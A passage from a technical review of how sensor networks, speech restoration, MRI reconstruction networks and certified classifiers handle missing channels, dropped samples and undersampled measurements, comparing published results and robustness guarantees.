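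The benchmark also never disables two channels at once, either at random or by choice. ISensD might cope well with losing two, since it trains with about half the channels missing. *From Faults to Features* reports that F2F's pretraining also helped when several sensors failed at once, but no attacker chose those sensors. The tyre task has 11 channels, so a tester could find the worst combination of two or three by trying all 55 pairs and 165 sets of three.

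Such a search should also cover other networks. Brandt and colleagues applied the three defences only to TST and trained each version once per dataset, so the ranking might change with a different design or another training run.

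## Lost sensors and dropped samples in monitoring data

In the virtual-sensor tests, training against small perturbations gave some protection when a channel failed. Kurosawa mainly did the reverse, training event detectors on missing channels and testing them on both missing channels and noise. Engineers often treat missing channels and noise as one problem, and Kurosawa suspected that engineers credit complicated network designs for robustness that comes from training.

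### Lost channels and noise

The detectors classify short recordings by whether they contain an event. The 28,462 recordings come from a Japanese network of earthquake sensors, an optical fibre in a geothermal well in Utah, and a database of machine vibrations. A laser can measure how much each part of the fibre stretches, so the fibre acts as a long row of sensors. Kurosawa converted every recording to eight channels of 256 samples.

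Kurosawa's own detector, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output stages, so it can keep working if some of them fail. The other three detectors are a convolutional network, a temporal convolutional network and a small transformer. Kurosawa trained all four with sensor dropout, and also trained a copy of CEPHALON without it.

The table gives each detector's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen recording with an event higher than a randomly chosen recording without one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Noise levels are in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the noise is as powerful as the signal, at −2.5 dB it is 1.8 times as powerful, and at −5 dB it is 3.2 times as powerful.

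| Detector | No stress | 4 of 8 channels lost | 7 of 8 lost | Noise, 0 dB | Noise, −2.5 dB | Noise, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON, no sensor dropout | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.808 | – | 0.603 |
| Convolutional | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.93 | 0.572 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.82 | 0.532 | 0.502 |
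| Transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.89 | 0.805 | 0.698 |

With four channels lost, training with sensor dropout raised CEPHALON's AUC from 0.741 to 0.982, without lowering it on complete data. Only about 6% of training examples lacked four or more channels, so the benefit extended to heavier losses than were common in training. The benefit largely disappeared with seven channels lost, which would be expected fewer than two times in each pass through the training data.

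A detector's score with missing channels was a poor guide to its score in noise. The convolutional network scored 0.986 with half of its channels missing but only 0.572, close to guessing, in the noise test at −2.5 dB. The transformer was the weakest of the four dropout-trained detectors with four channels missing but the second best at −2.5 dB.

### Does deletion training protect against noise?

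Removing sensor dropout from CEPHALON's training cut its AUC at −5 dB from 0.899 to 0.603, although neither version had trained on noise. This is possibly because sensor dropout makes a network less likely to rely on any single channel. If eight channels carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging them cuts the noise power to an eighth, a gain of 9 dB over using one channel. A detector that learns to spread its weight across channels because any of them may be missing would get some of this gain even without training on noise.

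The same argument should apply to the two convolutional networks, but they failed under noise despite the same training. Kurosawa calls training the dominant cause of CEPHALON's robustness to noise, because switching off seven of its eight branches and two of its three output stages only lowered the AUC to 0.853. But that test left the shared first part of the network intact, including a module that learns how the channels relate to one another. At −5 dB, CEPHALON without sensor dropout did better than either convolutional network with it. The benefit seems to depend on both the training and a suitable network, and Kurosawa also suspects that the two interact.

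Two missing comparisons limit what the experiment can show about transfer. Kurosawa didn't train the simpler detectors without sensor dropout, so it is unclear whether dropout made them better or worse at handling noise, or made no difference. Kurosawa also didn't train any detector on noise, so the results can't show whether noise training would protect against lost channels. In the virtual-sensor benchmark, deletion training didn't protect a transformer against a noisy channel, so CEPHALON's result may not be typical.

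The noise test may also have been easier than detecting events in real noise. Kurosawa scaled the noise to each recording's own power, so a loud recording received more noise than a quiet one. In a real well, background noise doesn't become quieter when there is no earthquake. Suppose a recording with an event has a power of 9 and one without has a power of 1. At −5 dB, their powers rise to about 37 and 4, and the first is still nine times as powerful. A detector that only measured loudness would rank them correctly at any noise level. Loudness is the main difference between fibre recordings with and without events, which may explain why CEPHALON's AUC on them rose from 0.893 at −5 dB to 0.907 at −10 dB, though with only 150 test recordings, chance could also explain such a small rise.

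CEPHALON kept its advantage in a repeat test with pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, but Kurosawa did not test recorded field noise. The published averages are over three random draws of the noise, not repeated training runs. The lost channels were also chosen at random, although finding the worst case would have meant testing only 70 sets of four.

### Filling a gap in time

A channel that otherwise works can also drop some of its samples, which can lower accuracy more than losing whole sensors. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Sense Less, Infer More*, tested a network that recognises 12 activities from wearable sensors. Removing each type of sensor with a probability of 0.5 lowered accuracy only from 99.12% to 99.08%. Reducing the sampling rate from 50 to 25 readings per second lowered it to 94.30%, and reducing it to five lowered accuracy to 87.04%. The comparison isn't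 quite fair. The system is designed to switch sensors off to save power, so its training had probably prepared it for missing sensors but not for lower sampling rates.

How well a fill value works depends on how quickly the signal changes. Take a channel with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the missing reading and the last valid one. The average squared error is then

- 1 for filling with the mean;
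- 2(1 − ρ) for repeating the last reading;
- 1 − ρ² for multiplying the last reading by ρ, which moves it towards the mean.

Repeating the last reading beats the mean only when ρ is above one half. If the correlation falls by a tenth with each step, the errors are as follows:

| Steps since last reading | ρ | Mean | Last reading | Last reading times ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
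| 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.99 |

A repeated reading is therefore a good substitute in a short gap and worse than the mean in a long one. The right choice can also depend on how the system measures error. In speech with 3% or 5% of its 20-millisecond frames missing, *Q-BWE* (2026) found that repeating the last frame sounded better than filling with zeros, but zeros could keep the waveform closer to the original. The formula suggests that this happens because a repeated frame can have the right loudness and pitch but be out of step with the missing wave.

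### Telling the model where the gaps are

Even the best fill value doesn't indicate how reliable it is. In *Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements*, Pasqual, Tomasetto and colleagues (2026) compared filling with masking, in which the model also receives a mask showing which readings are missing. Their networks reconstruct conditions over a whole region, such as the height and speed of the water, from recent readings at a few sensors.

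They tried several ways of using the mask. The simplest adds the mask as a second set of input channels. Another changes the transformer's attention so that it gives no weight to moments when every sensor had no reading. They also tested two versions of GRU-D, a recurrent network that moves the last reading towards the mean as a gap grows, at a rate learned from the data.

The table gives the average error on test data as a percentage of the range of values. In the simulated test, two of ten sensors always worked, and the other eight had scattered or continuous gaps. The North Sea test used four real water-level stations, one of which had no gaps. The test in the Øresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, used 12 stations, all with gaps.

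| Method | Simulated water | North Sea | Øresund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sensors without gaps | 4.37–4.60% | 0.96–1.02% | – |
| Mean fill | 3.77% | 0.94% | 1.26% |
| Median fill | 3.98% | 0.90% | 1.21% |
| Last reading | 3.90% | 0.88% | 1.29% |
| GRU-D (two versions) | 3.14–3.30% | 0.88–0.90% | 1.23–1.25% |
| Masking (seven versions) | 2.51–3.10% | 0.86–0.91% | 1.19–1.24% |

Even crude filling was better than discarding every sensor that had gaps. In the simulation, all seven versions of masking beat every kind of filling, and the best version had a third less error than mean fill.

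The real data only weakly support Pasqual and colleagues' conclusion that masking consistently beats filling. The simple version with extra input channels did best in the simulation, but in the North Sea it did slightly worse than repeating the last reading, and in the Øresund it did slightly worse than median fill. Pasqual and colleagues note that retraining can change the order of the best methods. The target data came from a computer model of the sea and didn't exactly match the real sensors, which adds an error that no treatment of gaps can remove.

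A more elaborate way of recovering the missing readings didn't help either. For sea surface temperatures from 20 buoys, a method that restores the lost values by solving an optimisation problem had the same 1.8% error as masking, but took 540 minutes to train, compared with 37 for masking.

### Carrying the state forward

A model of how the signal changes can predict what a missing reading would have been. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction. For a single quantity x that a sensor measures directly, the steps are

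prediction: x̂ = a · (previous estimate),

correction: new estimate = x̂ + K(y − x̂), with K = P / (P + R).

Here a describes how the quantity changes from one step to the next, y is the new reading, P is the uncertainty of the prediction, and R is the sensor's noise variance. If a reading is missing, the filter skips the correction and keeps its prediction. P usually grows during the gap, so the filter gives more weight to the first reading afterwards. A mask marks missing readings for a network, but the filter also tracks how uncertain its estimate has become.

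*Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* presents MRINE, a neural network that estimates a monkey's hand movements from two kinds of brain signal. One is the firing of nerve cells, recorded every 10 milliseconds. The other is the slower electrical activity of groups of cells, recorded every 50 milliseconds, so it has no reading at four out of every five time steps. MRINE learns a separate model of each signal's dynamics, uses it to fill in the gaps, and then combines the two signals.

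With 20 channels of each signal, the correlation between MRINE's estimates and the real movements was 0.611. It fell to 0.581 when the researchers filled the empty steps with zeros instead, and to 0.523 when training also rewarded the network for reproducing those zeros. With readings of both signals every 10 milliseconds, MRINE's correlation was 0.621, so losing four-fifths of the slower signal lowered it by only 0.010. The correlation for a rival method that filled the gaps with zeros fell from 0.579 to 0.479, even though that method could also use later readings.

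MRINE is trained with time-dropout, which removes readings of each signal with a probability of 0.3. The network skips the removed readings when estimating the brain's state and when calculating the training loss, so it never treats them as real zeros. To test the effect of time-dropout, the researchers removed 20% of the slower signal and a larger share of the faster one.

| Faster signal removed | Loss of accuracy with time-dropout | Loss of accuracy without it |
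|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 20.4% | 31.4% |

At moderate losses, MRINE's robustness seems to come mostly from its learned dynamics, since it coped fairly well with 40% of readings missing even without time-dropout training. The training mattered more when 80% were missing. But these tests removed readings independently, which mostly creates short gaps. Even with 80% missing, the average gap lasts only five steps, or 50 milliseconds, while a broken radio link could cause a gap of several seconds.

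Long gaps are harder because prediction errors build up and something unexpected may happen. In *Sequential estimation of disturbed aerodynamic flows from sparse measurements*, Mousavi, Jones and Eldredge (2025) used a related filter to estimate the airflow around a simulated wing from 11 pressure sensors. To simulate a failed sensor, they greatly increased its noise variance R, which makes K nearly zero for that sensor. They report that the filter then relied more on neighbouring sensors and its estimates stayed accurate. But their learned model can predict only the undisturbed flow, and it needs pressure readings to detect a gust. If every sensor failed as a gust arrived, the filter would keep predicting undisturbed flow.

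### Lost packets in speech

Internet calls travel in packets, some of which never arrive, so speech offers a direct way to measure how gap length matters. *UniPASE* (2026) describes a network that restores damaged speech, including speech with missing packets. The table shows a speech recogniser's word error rate on the damaged and restored recordings. The rate for undamaged speech was 8.25%.

| Longest run of lost packets | Damaged speech | Restored speech |
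|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 9.32% | 9.28% |
| 6–25 | 16.17% | 11.11% |
| 25–50 | 27.31% | 18.58% |
| 50–150 | 32.81% | 28.31% |

Gaps of up to six packets hardly affected the speech recogniser, so there was little accuracy to restore. With the longest gaps, some of which exceeded one second, the restoration network recovered less than a fifth of the lost accuracy. Gap length was a better guide to how much the network could recover than the share of packets lost. In recordings that lost more than 40% of their packets, restoration cut the error rate from 34.62% to 21.09%. A long gap can remove whole words, whereas short gaps leave speech on either side even when there are many of them.

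Restored speech can sound fine even when the words are wrong. Speech with the longest gaps scored 4.13 on an automatic quality measure after restoration, almost as high as the 4.22 for undamaged speech. Because restoration removes the audible gap, the next person or program to use the recording may have no sign that part of a sentence was missing and the network guessed it.

The network includes a detector that finds lost packets and masks them. Removing the detector from both training and use raised the character error rate from 12.80% to 16.79% on a set of recordings with many kinds of damage. By listening to examples, the researchers also noticed worse results without it on recordings that had noise or echo but no lost packets. They suggest that training with masked gaps teaches the network to use context, which helps with other damage too. This is further evidence that deletion training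 can help against noise, though the researchers did not measure that effect separately.

### When later readings move to the wrong time

All of these methods assume that each surviving reading stays at the right moment, which is no longer true once a gap closes up unnoticed. The harm then depends on how fast the signal varies. Kurosawa's fibre data have 500 samples per second and contain vibrations of up to 120 cycles per second. Losing two samples shifts the rest of the channel by four milliseconds, almost half a cycle of the fastest vibration, so peaks land where troughs should be. The correlation with the true signal is then −0.99, and the formula 2(1 − ρ) gives a squared error of nearly 4. By this measure, losing two samples unnoticed distorts the fastest vibration more than setting the whole channel to zero, which would give an error of 1. For a slow vibration of five cycles per second,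 the error would be only about 0.02.

A system that only detects whether an event occurred may tolerate such a shift, because the event still appears in the recording. The shift matters more when a system compares channels, for example to locate an earthquake from when its waves reach different sensors. Sensor dropout doesn't prepare a network for this, since it removes channels without shifting the others. A Kalman filter may detect a jump where the gap closed, but after that the channel looks normal, and only comparing it with another channel or a clock would reveal the shift. Edit-distance certificates, which a later section covers, address records that close up in this way.

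Time stamps from the sensor can reveal lost data. Perez-Serrano, Özer and colleagues (2026) studied a chest strap in *Connected but Late* that records the heart's electrical signal and sends it by Bluetooth in packets of 73 samples, each covering 0.56 seconds. If a program joined the packets end to end, one lost packet would make every later heartbeat appear 0.56 seconds early and would distort the interval between beats at the join. The strap stamps each packet with the time of its last sample, so the receiver can find the gap and leave space for it.

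A sample's arrival time is a poor substitute for a timestamp recorded when the sample was taken. In a stress test, Perez-Serrano and colleagues forced the strap to use radio channels that were busy with Wi-Fi traffic. The connection held, but 29% of samples were more than a second old on arrival in the median run, and 98% were in the worst run. The radio link added delays of up to 11 seconds. Wi-Fi had no measurable effect when the strap could avoid the busy channels, so such long delays may be uncommon in normal use. The study did not measure how the delays affected any model.

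Timestamps also depend on accurate clocks. In one session, the strap's clock and the receiving computer's clock drifted apart by 220 parts per million, which would add up to 0.8 seconds in an hour. A wristband in the same study stored its readings in files without sample times, so Perez-Serrano and colleagues could measure how much data arrived and how long the computer waited for it, but not how old each reading was.

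## Medical images rebuilt from fewer measurements

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), operators skip measurements on purpose, because a complete scan is slow and the patient has to lie still. In the earlier cases, the loss of packets, channels and camera images was unintended. MRI software has a record of which measurements are missing, so this is detected deletion. Problems arise when the pattern or amount of missing data differs from what a network was trained on.

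### What an MRI scanner measures

Each measurement in an MRI scan gives the strength and alignment of one wave pattern across the whole image, rather than the value of a single pixel. The full set of measurements is called k-space. Its centre holds the broad waves, which carry most of the contrast, and its edges hold the fine ones, which carry the detail. A Fourier transform, F, turns an image x into these measurements, so a shortened scan records m⊙Fx, where m is the mask.

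Scanners often collect k-space one line at a time, so skipping lines shortens the scan. At "4x acceleration" the scanner collects a quarter of the data, such as 80 of 320 lines.

A missing frequency changes the whole image, whereas a missing pixel affects only one place. For example, suppose a row of eight pixels is dark except for the second, which has a brightness of 8. If the scanner skips every second frequency and the software fills the gaps with zeros, the rebuilt row is 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0. The spot is half as bright as it should be, and a copy of it appears four pixels away. *A Comprehensive Survey on Magnetic Resonance Image Reconstruction* (2025) attributes this effect, called aliasing, to the regular spacing of the gaps. Irregular gaps spread the error out so that it looks more like noise.

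A row containing two spots of brightness 4 would have produced the same measurements, so no software could tell the two rows apart. Extra receiver coils help because each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. A coil that picks up the sixth pixel at half strength would record a total of 8 for the first row and 6 for the second. When the measurements from all the coils still fit more than one image, the software has to rely on assumptions about what bodies look like.

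### Two ways to fill in the rest

The classical approach, compressed sensing, assumes that a few numbers can describe the image, for example because it consists of smooth regions with few edges. It looks for an image that is simple in this sense and also fits the measurements y:

minimise over x: ‖m⊙Fx − y‖² + λR(x),

where R(x) grows as the image becomes less simple and λ sets the balance. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual form of its guarantee: if the noise has size at most η, the error is at most C·η for some small constant C. The guarantee depends on the sampling pattern. It can't hold for the evenly spaced mask and single coil in the example, where two very simple rows give identical data even without noise.

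The other approach trains a network on complete scans from which researchers have removed lines. The simplest networks take the zero-filled image and clean it up. "Unrolled" networks alternate between cleaning up and checking against the data:

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ − s·A*(Axᵗ − y) + N(xᵗ).

Here A applies the transform and the mask, A* turns the mismatch back into an image, s is a step size and N is the learned part. If the mask changes, the software can update A, but N was trained only to remove the artefacts of the old mask. A classical method has no N to retrain, though it may need a new λ.

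### When more data makes the image worse

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) ran three tests on six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, which rebuilds an image from X-ray measurements. The first test searched for a tiny change to the image that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. The second added small but clearly visible details, such as letters and playing-card symbols, to see whether they appeared in the reconstruction. The third changed the number of measurements without retraining the network.

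| Network | Training images | Sampling in training | Added symbols | With more measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | 60% | Kept | Cannot accept them |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | 20% | Blurred | Worse |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | 33% | Kept | Better |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | 15% | Partly lost | About the same |
| Ell 50 | CT, drawn ellipses | 50 lines | Lost | Worse |
| Med 50 | CT, patients | 50 lines | – | Worse |

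Tiny changes caused severe artefacts in AUTOMAP, Deep MRI and MRI-VN, and somewhat milder ones in Med 50. Deep MRI was fragile in this first test but performed best in the other two.

The third result is surprising because extra measurements can only add information. The row of eight pixels suggests a possible cause. A network trained only with every second frequency missing could learn to erase the ghost and double what remains, turning 4 back into 8. Given the complete data, it would start from the correct value of 8 and double it to 16. Checking the image against the measured data should limit such mistakes, which may be why Deep MRI improved. But MRI-VN, which is also an unrolled network, did not improve.

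Antun and colleagues conclude that a network must be retrained for each sampling pattern and amount of sampling, which could mean hundreds of networks for one scanner. This matters because some scanners let the operator choose a different amount for each scan.

### What the replies tested

The replies dealt mainly with the first test. Antun and colleagues had designed their perturbations to harm the networks, then fed the same perturbations to classical methods and found little damage. Genzel and colleagues thought this unfair and designed separate perturbations to harm a classical method. They tested more than 25 networks and, in every setting, found some that were at least as robust as the classical method. Some networks trained on noiseless data broke down under attack, but adding random noise to the training measurements prevented this.

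Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, separately attacked four methods, two of which used no training data. Each was vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. Perturbations designed for a network did much less harm to the classical method, and vice versa. All four also lost similar amounts of quality when the researchers switched to another knee dataset or from knees to brains.

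Neither reply repeated the third test. Genzel and colleagues added noise but didn't change the sampling between training and testing. They did compare two masks, using methods prepared for each. One collected about 17% of k-space along lines through the centre, and the other about 23% along parallel lines. Attacks left more visible streaks with the second mask, despite the extra data, for both the network and the classical method. The two tests used different versions of the scans, so the mask may not fully explain the difference.

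Darestani and colleagues used 4x acceleration throughout. The closest they came to changing the sampling was using a second knee dataset that happened to have a k-space grid of a different size. VarNet, their best network, was particularly sensitive to this difference, so they adjusted the grid before making the comparison. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the kind of change that Antun and colleagues had warned about. The replies seriously weaken the claim that networks are unusually fragile to noise, but they don't affect the finding about changed sampling.

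### Same amount of data, different pattern

In *A Unified Model for Compressed Sensing MRI Across Undersampling Patterns*, Jatyani, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how a change of sampling pattern affects reconstruction. They trained VarNet on knee scans sampled along evenly spaced lines, then tried it on other patterns that also kept a quarter of the data. They trained a second copy further on 3,474 examples covering six patterns, and did the same with their own network, a "neural operator" designed to work at any resolution. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 10 dB cuts the mean squared error to a tenth.

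| Mask | VarNet, one pattern | VarNet, six patterns | Neural operator, six patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced lines | 38.4 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| Random lines | 37.3 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| Radial | 27.0 | 35.5 | 36.2 |
| Poisson (scattered points) | 23.6 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Gaussian (scattered points) | 23.1 | 30.7 | 31.3 |

The first VarNet handled random lines but failed on the last three masks. On the Gaussian mask it lost about 15 dB, which is roughly 30 times the squared error, despite having at least as much data as before. Training on all six patterns recovered an average of 8.5 dB on those three masks, and the new architecture added only 0.6 dB more. Performance on evenly spaced lines fell by less than 1 dB. Some of the original loss was probably unavoidable, since the Gaussian mask remained the hardest even after training.

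*Towards Universal Learning-based Model for Cardiac Image Reconstruction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cardiac imaging competition in which one network had to handle three kinds of mask at accelerations from 4x to 24x. The organisers expected some entries to fail completely on certain patterns, so they weighted the scores by how often a method produced a usable image. They found that larger networks tended to do better and that "prompts" helped. A prompt is a learned set of numbers that adapts the network to the kind of input. *UPCMR* (Lyu, Rao and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses one prompt for the undersampling and another for spatial content. This resembles giving a network the mask alongside the filled data, as Pasqual and colleagues did with their water sensors.

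The following year's challenge, which *SDUM* (2025) describes, added hospitals that were absent from the training data. But the masks came from the same three families, and *CRUNet-MR-Univ* (2026) lists all three among the training data. These tests therefore measure robustness to unfamiliar scanners and patients more than to an unfamiliar mask. *Coarse-to-Fine 3D MRI Reconstruction via Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports "sampling-pattern robustness" for four masks, but still retrained every learned model for each one. This shows that the design works with many masks, but not that one trained network can handle a change of mask.

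The choice of mask can also improve the reconstructed image. In *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025) optimised the choice of measurements together with the network's parameters, looking for the measurements whose loss does the least harm rather than the most. With the number of radial measurements fixed, this raised one network's PSNR from 27.95 to 33.10.

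### Do defences against noise help when the mask changes?

*Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. At each clean-up step, SMUG runs the network on several copies of the image with random noise added, then averages the results. The paper compares SMUG with an undefended network and with one trained on measurements that projected gradient descent (PGD) had altered within an ℓ∞ bound. All three were trained at 4x acceleration, which keeps about a quarter of the measurements, and tested at 2x to 8x.

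Every method did best at 4x and produced worse images even at 2x, where it had twice as much data. The problem from 2019 therefore persisted in a network that checks its output against the measurements. The defences reduced the problem, and SMUG beat the undefended network at every changed rate. Adversarial training did slightly better than SMUG at 2x, but worse at all the other changed rates.

So defences against noise did carry over to some extent. One possible reason is that k-space values are so much larger at the centre that many readings near the edge may be smaller than the noise budget, in which case losing one would be a small perturbation even by the ℓ∞ measure. SMUG also first trains its clean-up network on complete images with added noise, which makes it less dependent on one mask's artefacts. Liang and colleagues didn't isolate either effect. They varied only the amount of data,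 always using random lines with a complete centre. They also prove a limit on how much noise can change SMUG's output, but the proof assumes that A stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a new mask.

Wattad and colleagues instead trained networks to handle bad masks. Their worst-case version uses the gradient to replace four collected lines that seem to matter most with four skipped lines that seem to matter least. They compared this with random shifts of the lines and with noise added to the image, then tested the networks on brain scans from another dataset. The table shows the change in PSNR, in decibels, relative to ordinary training with a fixed line mask.

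| Training | Transformer | U-Net (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case line swaps | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| Random line shifts | +0.04 | −0.46 |
| Image noise | −0.36 | −1.50 |

Noise clearly hurt here, but the gains from worst-case masks are tiny, and smaller than the variation between images. With radial masks the ranking was different, and image noise helped the U-Net as much as anything else did. Wattad and colleagues write that training on altered masks consistently improved quality, but their own figures don't quite support this. The final test also changed the dataset and not the mask, so it doesn't show whether such training protects against unexpected sampling. A test with a changed mask would be easy to add.

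### A convincing image with a wrong detail

The frequencies skipped in an MRI scan are known, but they don't correspond to any one part of the body, so no region can be marked as unknown the way a car can mark a missing LiDAR sector. Filling in the skipped frequencies with zeros leaves ghosts and blur that a radiologist can recognise as signs of missing data, but a trained network removes them.

When more than one image fits the measurements, the choice between them depends on prior assumptions, as *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains. Suppose a network trained on rows with one bright spot receives data from a patient with two. In the single-coil example, it could return one spot of brightness 8. The image would be sharp and fit every measurement, so checking it against the data would not reveal that one lesion was missing and the other looked twice as bright as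 it should. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review of clinical studies, calls such realistic additions and removals hallucinations and warns that the risk grows as scans collect less data.

Noise can have a similar effect. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) found that a small perturbation can put a false detail in one region while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Antun and colleagues noticed that their largest perturbation of Deep MRI produced an image any clinician would reject, whereas the smallest produced artefacts that were hard to dismiss and so could be more dangerous.

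Such errors barely change standard scores. Suppose a network erases a 3-by-3-pixel lesion from a 320-by-320 image, leaving each of those pixels wrong by half the full brightness range. A PSNR of 38 dB would fall by only about 0.6 dB, which is less than VarNet lost on evenly spaced lines when it learned the other patterns too. Averages can still be useful for choosing between methods. On 22 knee scans with real abnormalities, Darestani and colleagues found that the methods with the best overall quality also reproduced the small features best. But they also cite a scan from an earlier competition in which every network missed a torn meniscus, an injury that may need surgery.

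A network could instead flag the parts of an image that may be wrong. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) trained a module to predict the error at each pixel, using a mask at 6x acceleration with 5.3% of all lines in a fully sampled centre. When the researchers changed that share to 3% or 16%, the actual error rose and the predicted uncertainty rose with it, as it should. The 16% mask was a severe test because a 6x scan collects only about 16.7% of the lines, so almost none were left outside the centre to capture fine detail.

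## Guarantees that hold under deletion

A network that predicts its own error can flag an MRI image that may be wrong, but it can't prove that an answer would still hold if a particular part of the input were deleted. That proof is called a certificate. The certificates that work best against deletion all rely on deliberately deleting most of the input many times, running a network on what remains each time, and taking a vote among its answers.

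### Voting on a few pixels at a time

Levine and Feizi call their version randomized ablation. It keeps k of an image's d pixels at random, marks the rest as missing, and has a network classify the result. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common class.

Suppose an attacker changes ρ pixels. A sample that contains none of them is the same as before, so its vote can't change. The probability that a sample contains at least one is

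Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. The attack can lower the winner's share of the votes by at most Δ. If that share was above 1/2 + Δ, it is still above one half afterwards, and no other answer can have overtaken it.

Handwritten digit images of 28 by 28 pixels have d = 784. If each sample keeps k = 45 pixels and ρ = 8 pixels of the image are changed, about 62% of samples contain no changed pixel. Δ, the share that contain at least one, is therefore about 0.38, and the winner needs 88% of the votes. Protection against nine changed pixels requires 91%. Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee protection against twelve, because Δ is then more than one half.

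The proof never uses the new values of the changed pixels, so it also covers deletion with any fill value, as long as the image keeps its full length.

Counting every possible sample is impossible, so Levine and Feizi estimate the winner's share from 10,000 samples and use a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence. At least half of all test images are classified correctly with a guarantee at least as large as the one shown in the table.

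| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, ablation | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Keeping more pixels makes the network more accurate but shrinks the guarantee. With 100 pixels kept, accuracy on the digits rises to 98.8% and the median guarantee falls to four pixels.

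Levine and Feizi also attacked the digit classifier by searching for small sets of pixels that cause an error when changed. The attack needed a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 9 against an ordinary network in an earlier study. In that study, it needed only 4 against Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained to resist small changes across all pixels (ℓ∞ attacks). That network therefore did worse than the undefended one on this test, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

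### What it is worth to know where the gap is

A system that knows which pixels are missing can draw its samples from the survivors. These are exactly the samples of the complete image that would have avoided the missing pixels anyway. If the winner had a share p on the complete image, its share among them is at least

1 − (1 − p) / (1 − Δ),

which assumes the worst case, where every losing vote came from a sample that avoided the missing pixels. This stays above one half as long as p is above 1/2 + Δ/2, so the required margin is half as large. In the digit example, an 88% share protects against 8 altered pixels but against 23 missing ones whose positions are known. Coding theory gave a factor of two between errors and erasures, and here the advantage is nearly three.

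The mask also makes each sample more informative. A rival method fills the unchosen pixels with random colours, so the network can't distinguish them from real ones. Levine and Feizi calculate that, for ImageNet-sized images with about a tenth of the values kept, a sample with marked gaps carries about 116,000 bits of information and one with random colours about 51,000. The rival's median guarantee on ImageNet was a single colour value in one pixel. Filling the gaps with the mean grey instead of marking them lowered the median guarantee only from 8 pixels to 7 on the digits and left it at 7 on CIFAR-10. That exact grey is rare in real images, so the network can usually distinguish gaps from real pixels.

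### Records that close up

Randomized ablation requires every surviving value to stay in its original position. RS-Del, the edit-distance method by Huang and colleagues, drops this requirement. It deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability p, closes the gaps, and takes a vote over the predictions for many shortened copies.

The argument for missing pixels carries over almost unchanged. Suppose a fault removes r elements from a record. Applied to the complete record, RS-Del would delete all r of them with probability pʳ, and what remained would then have the same distribution as a sample of the shortened record. If μ is the winning class's share of the votes on the complete record, its share on the shortened one is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ. This bound doesn't require knowing where the missing elements were, because RS-Del closes the gaps in every sample.

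Insertions and substitutions have different formulas. If someone inserts r elements, a sample loses all of them with probability pʳ, so the winner's share is at least pʳμ. Substituting r elements lowers the share by at most 1 − pʳ, the counterpart of Δ. Setting each lower bound on the winner's share to one half and solving for r gives the radius, the largest number of edits that the certificate covers. The table shows the radius for p = 0.995, rounded down.

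| Edits allowed | Radius | Winner's share 90% | All 4,000 votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | log(2(1 − μ)) / log p | 321 | 1,297 |
| Insertions, with or without deletions | log(1/(2μ)) / log p | 117 | 138 |
| Any set that includes substitutions | log(3/2 − μ) / log p | 101 | 137 |

The last column uses μ = 0.99925 because 4,000 matching votes can't prove a share of exactly one. In their own table, Huang and colleagues count edits from the altered record back to the original, so the formula listed under insertions is the one for an attacker who only deletes.

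The insertion formula matters even when a fault only deletes data, because a system in operation has only the shortened record, and the complete record is that record with data inserted. A certificate calculated from complete test data shows how much loss the answer would withstand. To show that the missing data could not have changed the answer, the system has to calculate the certificate from the record it received, and the radius is then at most 138 instead of 1,297.

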